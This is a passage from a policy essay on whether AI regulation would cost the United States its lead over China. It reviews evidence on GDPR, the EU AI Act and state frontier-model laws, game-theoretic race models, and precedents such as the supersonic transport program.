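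Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared investment in European technology ventures with investment in American and other ventures before and after the law. European ventures got fewer deals and less money, and the young, data-related and consumer-facing ones did worst. The estimate differs between versions of the study. A press release from the research group DCI, *GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth*, gives 26% fewer deals a month and 34% less money per deal. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* gives the published article's estimate as a 36% drop in investment.

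American investors moved away from European ventures after Europe's privacy law took effect, though some stayed in by investing alongside European partners, according to *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025). A chart in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows their European deals falling from around 80 a month to 50 while their deals at home rose from 200 to about 350. These investors could easily put their money elsewhere, which would be harder under an American rule on frontier models. Only China has a comparable set of companies to invest in, and the US government restricts American investment in Chinese AI.

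The effect of regulation also depends on company size. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) reviews a study of 61 countries in which companies heavily exposed to European markets lost 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales after GDPR. Small technology firms lost more, while large providers of IT services showed no significant decline. Of the companies covered in this literature, these large providers most closely resemble frontier developers.

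Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen find mixed evidence on the effects of regulation, but much more consistent evidence on the effects of uncertainty about the rules. Companies that can't predict the rules put off investments they couldn't reverse. In American medical technology, the first device of a new kind takes about a third longer to get approval than later ones, and the gap shrinks when regulators publish objective guidance. Like the maker of that first device, a frontier AI developer often has a product that no regulator has seen before.

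This finding counts against both vague laws and the December 2025 order on state AI laws. While the federal government challenges the state laws in court, companies have to plan for either outcome, and Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen suggest that the order may itself disrupt innovation.

### Early evidence from the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, proposed in April 2021 and adopted in 2024, is the most obvious place to look for the effect of an AI law. But it is very recent, and the first studies mostly measure reactions to the proposal.

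Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, compared applications to the European Patent Office in 2021 with the 2016–2020 average. Core AI applications grew by 98% in the EU and 79% in the United States. Tomić and Dragičević count this as evidence against the idea that regulation stifles innovation, but it is hardly evidence about the AI Act. The Act was proposed in 2021, the last year compared, and most inventions filed that year must have come from research that began before the proposal.

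Their evidence on GDPR is more informative and less reassuring. European patent applications in privacy technology grew by 23%, while American ones grew by 47%. Europe comes out ahead, with growth of 71% against 44%, only when they restrict the count to "high quality" patents, defined as those with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three countries. That filter seems to favor Europe, because a French company and a German one meet the two-country test while companies in California and Texas do not.

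Tomić and Dragičević also built a synthetic EU, a weighted mix of the United States and Japan that matched Europe's record before GDPR. After 2018 the real EU fell 4.6 percentage points behind it. To see whether chance could explain this, they repeated the exercise for 11 other countries as if each had adopted the law. The EU's result ranked third of the 12, and the probability of ranking that high by chance is 25%. Even for first place, the probability would have been one in 12, or about 8%, so the test could not have met the usual 5% standard however much damage GDPR did. The result therefore doesn't show that GDPR was harmless.

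*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a study published by the International Monetary Fund, examines share prices around the April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act. Companies that combined a large European presence with fast hiring in AI did better than others, and the effect was stronger for those with earlier compliance experience. Investors apparently expected the law to favor companies that already knew how to handle EU regulation. That fits the evidence from GDPR, in which newcomers carry most of the burden, but the study shows only which companies gained relative to others.

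Europeans have also had to wait for some AI products. FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, But AI Is Everywhere* (2026), a critique of the AI Act from a Saudi-based foundation, points to delayed launches, missing features and late access to frontier models. Tomić and Dragičević mention that Meta and Apple have blamed EU rules for holding back AI releases in Europe. These delays hurt European users and businesses. They slow an American developer much less, because it has already built the model and can sell it everywhere else in the meantime.

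### Rules that help companies sell or raise money

Regulation sometimes attracts investment. Santos, Martins and Soares (2026) compared European cryptocurrency companies, which came under a new EU law, with similar companies in California, Hong Kong and Singapore. They found that the law raised venture funding by 7% to 9% a quarter. Funding for later-stage companies rose by 14% to 17%, while early-stage funding did not change significantly. Presumably a license does more to reassure investors when a company already has a business to license.

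Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which new companies test products under supervision. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which calls the trade-off between regulation and innovation largely illusory, cites figures showing that companies in the sandbox got authorization 40% faster than usual and that those that completed testing attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The investment figure surely overstates the benefit, because companies that get into such a program and complete it were probably better prospects to begin with. Calling the trade-off "largely illusory" is also too strong, given the studies of European start-ups.

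Frontier developers could gain in a similar way from a trusted safety test. A hospital or bank that hesitates to buy an untested model might buy a tested one, which would help the United States compete for customers. However, the evidence on trust is thin so far. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen report only small improvements in consumer trust from some privacy laws.

### What the laws cost

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the American laws that apply most directly to frontier developers. Both require developers to publish information about their models and report serious incidents, but neither requires government approval before release. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York allows 72 hours for an incident report, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent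 danger of death. In both states, the maximum fine starts at $1 million per violation.

The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the result as another separate state standard. It is, but a company can obey both laws by always meeting the shorter deadline. Differing rules cost much more when obeying one means breaking another, or when each state requires its own tests.

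Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks that supporters of such laws play down their cost. For AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, he had leading AI models read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours of work it would require. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unverified document that someone generated with Anthropic's Claude, contains an estimate of this kind, 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Anthropic is itself subject to the act, and the document describes the version before the final amendments.

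Even 2,800 hours is about 1.4 full-time jobs. At $500 an hour, that costs $1.4 million, less than 0.3% of annual revenue for the smallest company that faces the act's heavier duties. If the estimate is ten times too low, the company would need 14 full-time employees, which still would not delay a frontier model by a month. SB 53 imposes similar duties, so its cost should be similar, and companies can reuse much of the paperwork from one state in the other.

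The alarming figures concern a different kind of law, Colorado's 2024 AI act, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems and so covered many ordinary businesses. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for the businesses that would have paid to comply, cites a projection of 40,000 lost jobs and $7 billion in lost output from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank that favors free enterprise. The institute estimates that each technology job supports another 2.67 jobs elsewhere. If it applied that multiplier here, direct losses would account for about 11,000 of the 40,000 jobs.

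Colorado has since replaced the act with a narrower one, according to O'Melveny's *State AI Regulatory Landscape Continues to Evolve* (2026), so the projection no longer describes a law in force. Even the original act exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its risk assessments, according to S&P Global. Crenshaw also counts more than 1,100 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2025, but bills impose no compliance costs until they pass.

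At least one official estimate exists for rules of this type. California commissioned economists to estimate the cost of its privacy regulations on risk assessments and automated decisions. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) concludes that such rules could cost the economy billions of dollars. In a longer version on the forum LessWrong, Rinehart treats California's assessment as a lower bound for laws like Colorado's. A total for the whole economy can be large because many businesses each pay a little, and readers can infer almost nothing from it about how fast OpenAI or Google can train a model.

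Checking a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, such as software that screens job applicants, costs six figures, according to TechRound's *Experts Comment*. A start-up of three people faces the same requirements as a company of 10,000. TechRound also cites a February 2026 survey by ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, in which 58% of EU and UK developers reported that regulation had delayed launches. The average loss per company was between €94,000 and €322,000 a year. ACT lobbies for companies like these, and the respondents were estimating their own losses. Still, the numbers are plausible for small firms, and losses of that size would be serious for many of them.

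### When delay uses up a lead

Suppose the United States leads by *L* months, and a rule adds *d* weeks to each generation of American models, beyond any delay that Chinese rules impose on Chinese ones. Take the worst case, in which each generation waits for the last one's release. A month has about 4.3 weeks, so if both countries otherwise improve at the same speed, the lead runs out after *g* generations, where

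*g* = 4.3 × *L* / *d*

A lead of seven months is about 30 weeks. If each generation loses four weeks, the lead disappears during the eighth.

The answer changes if the rival copies released models, for example through distillation. Let *k* be the share of the rival's progress that comes from copying. The rival can't copy a model that isn't out yet, so a delay of *d* weeks also holds the rival back by *k* × *d* weeks. The lead then shrinks by only (1 − *k*) × *d* weeks per generation, and lasts for

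*g* = 4.3 × *L* / ((1 − *k*) × *d*)

| American lead | Delay per generation | Lead runs out, no copying | Lead runs out, half of progress copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 week | 18th generation | 35th generation |
| 4 months | 4 weeks | 5th | 9th |
| 4 months | 12 weeks | 2nd | 3rd |
| 7 months | 1 week | 31st | 61st |
| 7 months | 4 weeks | 8th | 16th |
| 7 months | 12 weeks | 3rd | 6th |

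A rival that only copies never overtakes the leader, however long the delay, because once it caught up it would have nothing left to copy. Nobody knows the value of *k* for China. Distillation suggests that it is well above zero, but Chinese companies also train very large models themselves, so it is surely below one.

The four-week rows are the relevant ones for anyone worried about the race. A company that would normally release six models a year, but had to wait for each to be approved before working on the next, would lose a four-month lead in about a year if its rival did no copying, and in about two years if copying supplied half of the rival's progress. That would be a strong argument against such a law, or for applying it only to major new models. But if the company trains its next model during the test, the four-week delay counts only once, and a seven-month lead falls to six months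 and stays there.

For SB 53 and the RAISE Act, *d* is close to zero, so the race argument is weak against these two laws. It is much stronger against a mandatory licensing system in which officials work slowly and have no deadline.

### Chips, electricity and engineers

A delay is easier to judge when compared with other things that slow developers down. If a company's computing power grows fourfold every year and its progress depends on nothing else, losing half its chips would set it back six months, and losing a tenth would set it back about four weeks. A 30-day delay to its release schedule would therefore set it back about as much as losing a tenth of its computing power.

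This calculation probably exaggerates the importance of chips. China has about a seventh of the computing capacity of the United States, so the same arithmetic would put it 17 months behind, but the best estimates of the gap are four to nine months. Even if chips matter only half as much as the calculation implies, decisions about exporting them can change the gap more than any disclosure law can.

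Waiting for electricity can delay AI development just as a mandatory waiting period can. If a training run needs a new data center, and the data center waits six months for a grid connection, the run starts six months late unless the company can find computing power elsewhere. Six consecutive 30-day tests would cause about the same delay.

The effect of immigration policy is harder to measure in weeks of delay. American Affairs lists talent along with data, energy and computing power as things a country must bring together to compete at the frontier. When an engineer is refused a visa, American laboratories lose that person for as long as the refusal stands, and the engineer may go to work for a competitor. A testing rule delays a model but doesn't remove the people who built it. A government that accepts the premise that regulation slows AI development has good reason to worry about its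 visa policy too.

### The case that regulation would not cost the lead

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding made the best-known case against the premise that regulation would set the United States back in its AI competition with China, in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023). They argued that fears of losing to China were "overblown". Chinese researchers had told them that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind. Chinese developers relied on foreign research, so they would probably slow down if the leaders did. Chinese developers also relied on foreign chips. Of the Chinese models whose chips Toner, Xiao and Ding could identify, 17 used Nvidia's and only three used Chinese ones. Chinese developers also already worked under stricter rules than American developers did.

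The first of these claims has become less convincing. When the lead was two or three years, almost any reasonable rule could be adopted without erasing it, and legislators did not need a break-even calculation. The lead is now only months, and by May 2026 the Washington Examiner opinion article *The US-China AI war heats up* was describing China as having nearly caught up. Beijing has also dropped some of the harshest requirements that Toner, Xiao and Ding expected to hurt Chinese companies, including the draft rule that training data be true and accurate.

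Their other points have held up better. Chinese companies are still short of advanced chips and learn a great deal from American releases. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2026) says that American companies have far more capital and computing power, which gives them an advantage "regardless of what regulations emerge." It also notes that China kept innovating while it regulated. Chinese developers closed most of the gap under rules that made them test and register their chatbots before release. Perhaps they would have closed it faster without those rules, and enforcement was often lenient, but their progress is hard to reconcile with the idea that regulating AI means falling behind.

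The country that invents a technology may not be the one that gains most from it. In Senate testimony titled *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) argued that a country's technological power depends heavily on how widely its businesses adopt new technology (diffusion), and that China is much weaker at this than its inventions suggest. If Ding is right, the United States is most likely to lose its position through rules that make it hard for ordinary companies to use AI, rather than rules that make a few developers test their models.

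Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which began on March 31, 2023, suggests how much access to AI can matter. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* summarizes research that compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%. The ban suddenly cut off a product people were already using, so it was much harsher than any of the American laws described here.

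## Whether a lead is worth the risk, and whether rules can wait

A rule that makes a country lose its lead in AI might still be worth having if it prevents a harm worse than coming second. The priority premise is that coming second is worse. There is little historical evidence to test this, because the worst harm in question, people losing control of an AI more capable than they are, has never happened. Researchers have used game theory instead. They specify what each competitor wants and can do, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. These models show what someone has to believe for the premise to hold, but not how dangerous AI is.

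### Two teams and the price of safety

Much of the later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s*, using the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Here *e* measures enmity, which is how much a team minds losing to another. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

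Suppose both teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*, in units in which complete safety costs 1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by going just below *s* − *D*, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). So the follower holds back as long as

*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*

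The leader wants to be as safe as possible without letting the follower overtake it, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.25, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity rises to 0.5, safety falls to 0.4. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

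This partly supports the race argument, because a larger lead leaves more room for safety. But halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, so a policy that lengthens the lead but makes the rival more hostile, as export controls on chips might, could leave the leader no safer than before.

Armstrong and colleagues did not model regulation, but their payoffs can show what happens if a law makes only the leader completely safe. The follower can then win with a safety level just under 1 − *D*, and it will want to whenever *D* is smaller than *e*. If it does, the leader's country gets (1 − *D*)(1 − *e*). Without the law, the leader would have won and received *D*/*e*, since a winner's payoff equals its safety level.

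| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety and payoff without the law | Leader's payoff with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The leader loses the race under the law in every row. Yet with a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.25 or 0.5, the leader's country is still better off with the law, because it loses to a rival that had to skimp on safety only slightly, whereas without the law the leader could have stayed ahead only by taking very large risks. With a lead above 0.2, the law never helps the leader. So in this model, a close race can be a reason for the leader to adopt the law, although it is usually given as the reason to loosen the rules.

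The exception is enmity near 1, where the law always leaves the leader worse off. The priority premise therefore holds only if the rival's safe victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the teams choose only once, the winner takes everything, only the winner can cause a disaster, and every precaution slows a team down. The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know about their capabilities. If two teams with enmity of 1 draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, the chance is 50% when neither team knows either capability, even its own, and 67% when both teams know both. With five teams and full information, it is 83%.

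### A rival that is behind but still in the race

In the model above, the follower never gambles, because the leader cuts its own safety until gambling is no longer worthwhile. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that learn about a technology over time and decide whether to deploy it before they know how to make it safe. If hostility is moderate, or the follower is not very capable, the follower waits unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the follower is fairly close to the leader, it deploys before it knows how to make the technology safe, because that is its best chance of winning. In that case, the shared danger falls if the follower catches up.

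China is several months behind, so it looks more like the capable kind of follower. If hostility is high, slightly extending the American lead could frustrate China but leave it close enough to try to catch up by taking risks. A much longer lead might make those risks pointless, so a small increase could be worse than a large one or none.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that players also responded to what their opponent had just done. Participants in an experiment are not governments, but this pattern would worry a country in the lead.

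### Does one country's caution make anyone safer?

The newer models differ on whether a large enough danger stops a race, mostly because they are built on different assumptions about a country that slows down alone.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organization RAND, have two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays when

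(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.3, so that the left side is 1.2. If *c* is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 6 when they could have had 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, mutual caution becomes stable, but mutual acceleration remains stable too, so the countries need some way to trust each other.

Even then, the best reply to a rival that accelerates is to accelerate too. This follows from an assumption that Abraham and colleagues list among their limitations, that one accelerating country is enough to create all of the danger. A cautious country then faces the full danger with less chance of the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result in a similar way. Because the catastrophe enters every player's payoff identically, it cancels out of the decision,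 and the players race however large it is.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the danger depend on how careful the winner was. Their subject is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of losing control and pausing carries none. Let a safe victory be worth 1 and a safe defeat 0, and suppose a small advantage in capability matters a good deal. Their formulas then give these thresholds:

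- Two evenly matched countries can sustain a mutual pause if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.
- One of them will pause alone, against a rival that keeps racing, if losing control is at least 8.9 times as bad.
- A leader that would win an equal race nine times out of ten will pause alone if losing control is about as bad as winning is good.
- The follower in that last race keeps going, even against a leader that has paused, unless losing control is at least 3.7 times as bad.

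In this model, a country that "pauses" can still win, so pausing resembles running a slow and perfectly safe program more than a moratorium. The 15% figure is an interpretation of expert surveys, and two of the paper's seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Still, anyone who thinks losing control could mean human extinction will probably put the harm well above these thresholds.

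In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also find that enough danger stops a race. They model two firms that can slow down or speed up at any time, though they think the results might apply to the United States and China. Danger arises when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Both firms race when danger is low. When danger is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and in between either outcome is possible. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities. The earlier finding was the opposite, that information makes a race more dangerous, presumably because the teams in that older model move only once, while the firms here can respond to what they see.

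Which assumption fits depends on the harm. If the worry is that the first superintelligence escapes control, its developer's care matters most, so American caution helps a lot while American companies lead. Caution in America does much less to stop criminals from attacking hospitals with a freely downloadable model, because that danger depends on the least careful developer capable of building one. The race argument is therefore stronger against rules on misuse than against rules meant to keep frontier systems under control, at least where foreign models can do the same damage.

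### The case for accepting the risk

A hostile government with far better AI than anyone else might be able to defeat its rivals' defenses, find their missile submarines and dictate terms to them. It might also become impossible to overthrow, since it would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials or workers. Past tyrannies have ended through defeat, revolt, succession crises or economic failure, and advanced AI could protect a regime against all four. If that is a serious possibility, accepting a modest risk of accidents to prevent it looks reasonable.

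Leopold Aschenbrenner added an argument about safety, which Rendall and colleagues quote: "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver." A country that is well ahead, unlike one that is level with its rival, can give up part of its lead to make its systems safe and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This argument fits the formula *D*/*e* and is the best version of the priority premise, because it treats the lead as a means to safety.

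How much safety a lead can buy depends on how the rival makes progress. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that a follower learns less from a leader that has stopped, because it runs out of things to copy. With *L* again the lead in months and *k* the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying, measured when the leader stops, Gan's formula for constant research speeds gives a catch-up time of

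*L* × ln(1/(1 − *k*)) / *k*

With a six-month lead, the leader could pause for about eight months if half of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and for about 12 months if four fifths does. That time would be useful for safety work, though nobody knows whether it would be enough.

Having time for safety work also doesn't guarantee that a government will use it. Aschenbrenner's plan needs a government that will stop while it is winning, but the arguments made against each safety rule today (the race is close, the rival won't wait) could still be made then. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that much safety research aims to measure how dangerous a system is, and that such measurements are far less useful to a developer that can't risk slowing down if the system proves dangerous.

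Rendall and colleagues describe three risks in racing. The United States could lose the race. Racing could also lead to war, because it pushes armed forces to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and because AI is much harder to count than missiles, so each side may misjudge who is stronger. Finally, nobody might control the winning system, in which case its owner would lose along with everyone else and get none of the benefits that justified the risk.

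Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the belief that motivates racing could also lead to war. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, then a state about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack first. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that war would follow, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. They also note that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in the United States.

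Because the last risk is shared, the inequality *p* × *V* > *H* from the start of this reference changes. If losing control is at least as bad as losing the race, a rule is worth having whenever it lowers the chance of losing control by more than it raises the chance that the rival wins. For example, a rule would meet this test if it cut the chance of losing control by two percentage points and raised the rival's chance of winning by one. The case for a rule is weaker if the rival would be more careless after winning, because falling behind would then also raise the chance of losing control.

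A person can still reject the rule if they think permanent tyranny is worse than extinction. That means an enmity above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues leave out. The view is coherent, but few politicians who cite China have said they hold it. Ordinary harms, such as fraud or discrimination, don't overlap with losing the race in this way, so the priority premise has to be argued separately for each rule.

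Bad timing can also make a well-meant rule backfire. Gan built a scenario in which catastrophe occurs 80% of the time if both countries race at full speed. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts this to 29%, almost as low as the 27% from a joint pause. But a monthly ceiling on risk, applied only in the leading country, makes the world more dangerous because it slows the leader late, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

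These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe under a joint 24-month pause rises from 7% to 79%.

### What waiting can teach, and what it costs

Under the sequence premise, a country could avoid all this by securing the lead now and regulating later. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why this is difficult. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called Collingridge's dilemma. For example, a city council in 1910 could have restricted cars without much trouble, but it had little idea of the smog and sprawl they would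 cause. Fifty years later the damage was clear, but restricting cars was much harder because most voters drove to work.

People who want to wait rely on the first half of the dilemma, and they are right that early rules often aim at the wrong thing. For example, the computing threshold in New York's RAISE Act will miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less computing power.

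A small calculation shows the value of waiting. Suppose a rule costs 20 a year, and there is a 10% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, it would do 100 of harm a year without the rule and none with it. After one year everyone will know whether the technology is dangerous, and the calculation covers that year and the ten after it.

- If legislators act now, the first year costs 20 and prevents 10 of harm on average, a net loss of 10. After that they keep the rule only if they need it. This is worth 80 a year for ten years with a probability of 10%, or 80 on average. The total is 70.
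- If they wait, they avoid the loss of 10 and still get the 80, provided that the later rule works just as well.

Waiting is better, but only if at least seven eighths of the protection is still available a year later. If by then interested companies can block the rule, or the dangerous models are already on thousands of computers, acting now is better. If legislators can never repeal the rule, acting now loses 10 in each of the 11 years, and waiting is much better.

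Whether rules can wait depends on which would be harder to undo, the rule or the technology. Legislatures can replace an AI law fairly quickly, as Colorado did, or write an expiry date into it, but they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. This favors regulating the release of dangerous models early, and waiting to regulate uses that could still be stopped next year.

Legislators also learn from waiting only if someone collects the information. A law that requires incident reports and published safety plans costs little and lets them see whether they need a stricter one, so the value of information is a reason to pass such laws early. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes a similar case for tracking AI hardware, monitoring chips and showing governments what companies' models can do. These steps would let a government restrain AI development later if it had to, without halting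 it now.

Agreements between countries may get harder to keep as computing power grows. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats at the start of a joint pause needs 12 months to catch the leader, but one that cheats two years into the pause needs only 5.7 months because it has many more chips. This leaves the other side less time to notice and respond, so it needs more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Cheaper monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile for longer, but developing it takes work before any agreement begins.

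### A three-year exemption that became permanent

American internet policy offers a precedent for delaying rules. In October 1998 President Clinton signed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out online commerce. Supporters said a young industry needed protection from thousands of state and local tax authorities. States that already taxed access could continue. Congress also set up a commission to study what should come next, but it could not reach the two-thirds majority needed for formal recommendations.

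Congress extended the ban in 2001, 2004 (more than a year after it had lapsed), and 2007, then several times for short periods in 2014 and 2015. In February 2016 President Obama signed a law that made it permanent, and the exception for states with older taxes ended in 2020. By 2016 the internet was no longer a young industry, but ending the ban would have meant a new charge on almost every household's bill, and few members of Congress wanted to vote for that.

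One tax law isn't enough to show that a delay in AI rules would also become permanent. Many economists and voters may think that taxing internet access is a bad idea, in which case Congress made a good policy permanent. Waiting might also make some safety rules impossible to introduce, which isn't true of a tax. And delayed rules are sometimes adopted eventually. For decades a Supreme Court doctrine, separate from the 1998 act, kept states from making most out-of-state sellers collect sales tax. The Court abandoned it in 2018, and states soon began collecting the tax from online shops.

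The act does show that an expiry date is weak assurance that a ban will end. Congress kept renewing the ban, even though doing nothing would have let states tax again. Under an ordinary delay to AI regulation, doing nothing leaves the technology unregulated, so companies that favor the delay can prolong it even more easily. A legislator who sincerely intends to regulate later could reverse this default by writing the later rule into the same statute, to take effect on a set date unless Congress votes to stop it.

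## Who makes the argument, and how it was used before AI

American officials and companies warned about foreign rivals in policy disputes long before AI. They did so to argue for building a supersonic airliner in the 1960s, for overruling cities on 5G antennas in 2018, and against antitrust bills in 2021. Enough time has passed to compare those warnings with what happened.

### An airliner to beat Concorde

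Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that would cross the Atlantic at about twice the speed of sound. Najeeb Halaby, the head of the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), had been lobbying for an American supersonic transport (SST) since the year before. *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (Horwitch, 1982) recounts that after the agreement, Halaby told President Kennedy that if Concorde succeeded, the United States would lose its leadership in civil aviation and more than 50,000 jobs, and an American president might one day have to fly in a foreign aircraft.

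Pan American, the main American airline on international routes, announced an order for six Concordes on June 4, 1963. Kennedy announced the American supersonic airliner program the next day. His proposal to Congress gave three possible reasons for stopping it later: technical problems that nobody could solve, poor economics, and sonic booms that disturbed the public too much. *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history from the 1970s, concludes that all three problems occurred. The research institute whose market estimates the proposal used had already found "no economic justification" for the project.

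A sonic boom follows a supersonic aircraft along its whole route, in a strip tens of miles wide. In 1964 the FAA tested public reaction by subjecting Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. Only 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. More than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 filed claims for broken glass and plaster. The American design then grew to more than twice its planned weight, and its expected boom became much stronger than those in the test. "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom," an unnamed official told the *New York Times*.

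In private, most senior officials doubted that Concorde was much of a threat. Horwitch drew on the records of the committee that oversaw the American program, which was chaired by Robert McNamara, the defense secretary. In 1965 the director of the CIA advised the committee to take British and French forecasts with "quite a large" grain of salt, and McNamara said the country need not feel pressed by Concorde's schedule. But the president of the airline TWA warned the committee in 1966 that anyone writing Concorde off was being "very unrealistic." No major official took the Soviet rival, the Tu-144, seriously as a commercial threat, although speakers used it in Cold War rhetoric. The FAA still kept returning to the foreign threat, and Horwitch thinks the program might have collapsed long before 1971 without that threat.

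In 1969, President Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic transport program. One found that the foreign threat was not materializing, and the other recommended canceling the program. Nixon tried to keep both reviews confidential and continued the program. The first reason he gave, in *Remarks Announcing Decision To Continue Development of the Supersonic Transport* (1969), was "I want the United States to continue to lead the world in air transport."

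Over the next year and a half, campaigners made the noise a national issue, and economists as different as Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith opposed the project. In March 1971 the House voted 215–204 and the Senate 51–46 to end its funding. In May the Senate rejected an attempt to revive the project by 58–37, according to The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971). In *Statement About Senate Action Disapproving Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* (1971), Nixon called the March vote "a severe blow" to American leadership in aerospace. Senator Barry Goldwater predicted that within ten years the United States would no longer lead the world in building airframes.

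American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde Jet* describes what happened to Concorde after it won the race to build a supersonic airliner. It carried about 100 passengers and burned more fuel than a Boeing 747, which held up to 452. Pan American and TWA dropped their options in 1973. Only the British and French state airlines bought the plane, and the two governments absorbed billions of dollars in development costs. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers only in 1977 and 1978. Europe's Airbus overtook Boeing in deliveries in 2003, but it did so with ordinary subsonic jets.

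Halaby and his successors were right that the Europeans were ahead and would not give up, but wrong about what first place was worth. The contest premise about AI also combines a claim about the rival with a claim about the value of first place, and evidence that China is close supports only the claim about the rival.

The comparison has limits. Congress was deciding whether to pay for an airliner, and economists could estimate how many tickets it would sell, but nobody can make that kind of estimate for superintelligence. Being first can also matter a great deal, as it did with the atomic bomb, although Germany, the rival the United States feared, turned out to be far behind.

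### The race to 5G

The fifth generation of mobile networks, 5G, reaches its highest speeds with signals that don't travel far, so phone companies wanted to put small antennas on streetlights and utility poles. Members of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) said the United States might need 800,000 of these "small cells" within a decade. Cities, which own many of the poles, charged rent, were slow to process applications and had preferences about how the equipment looked.

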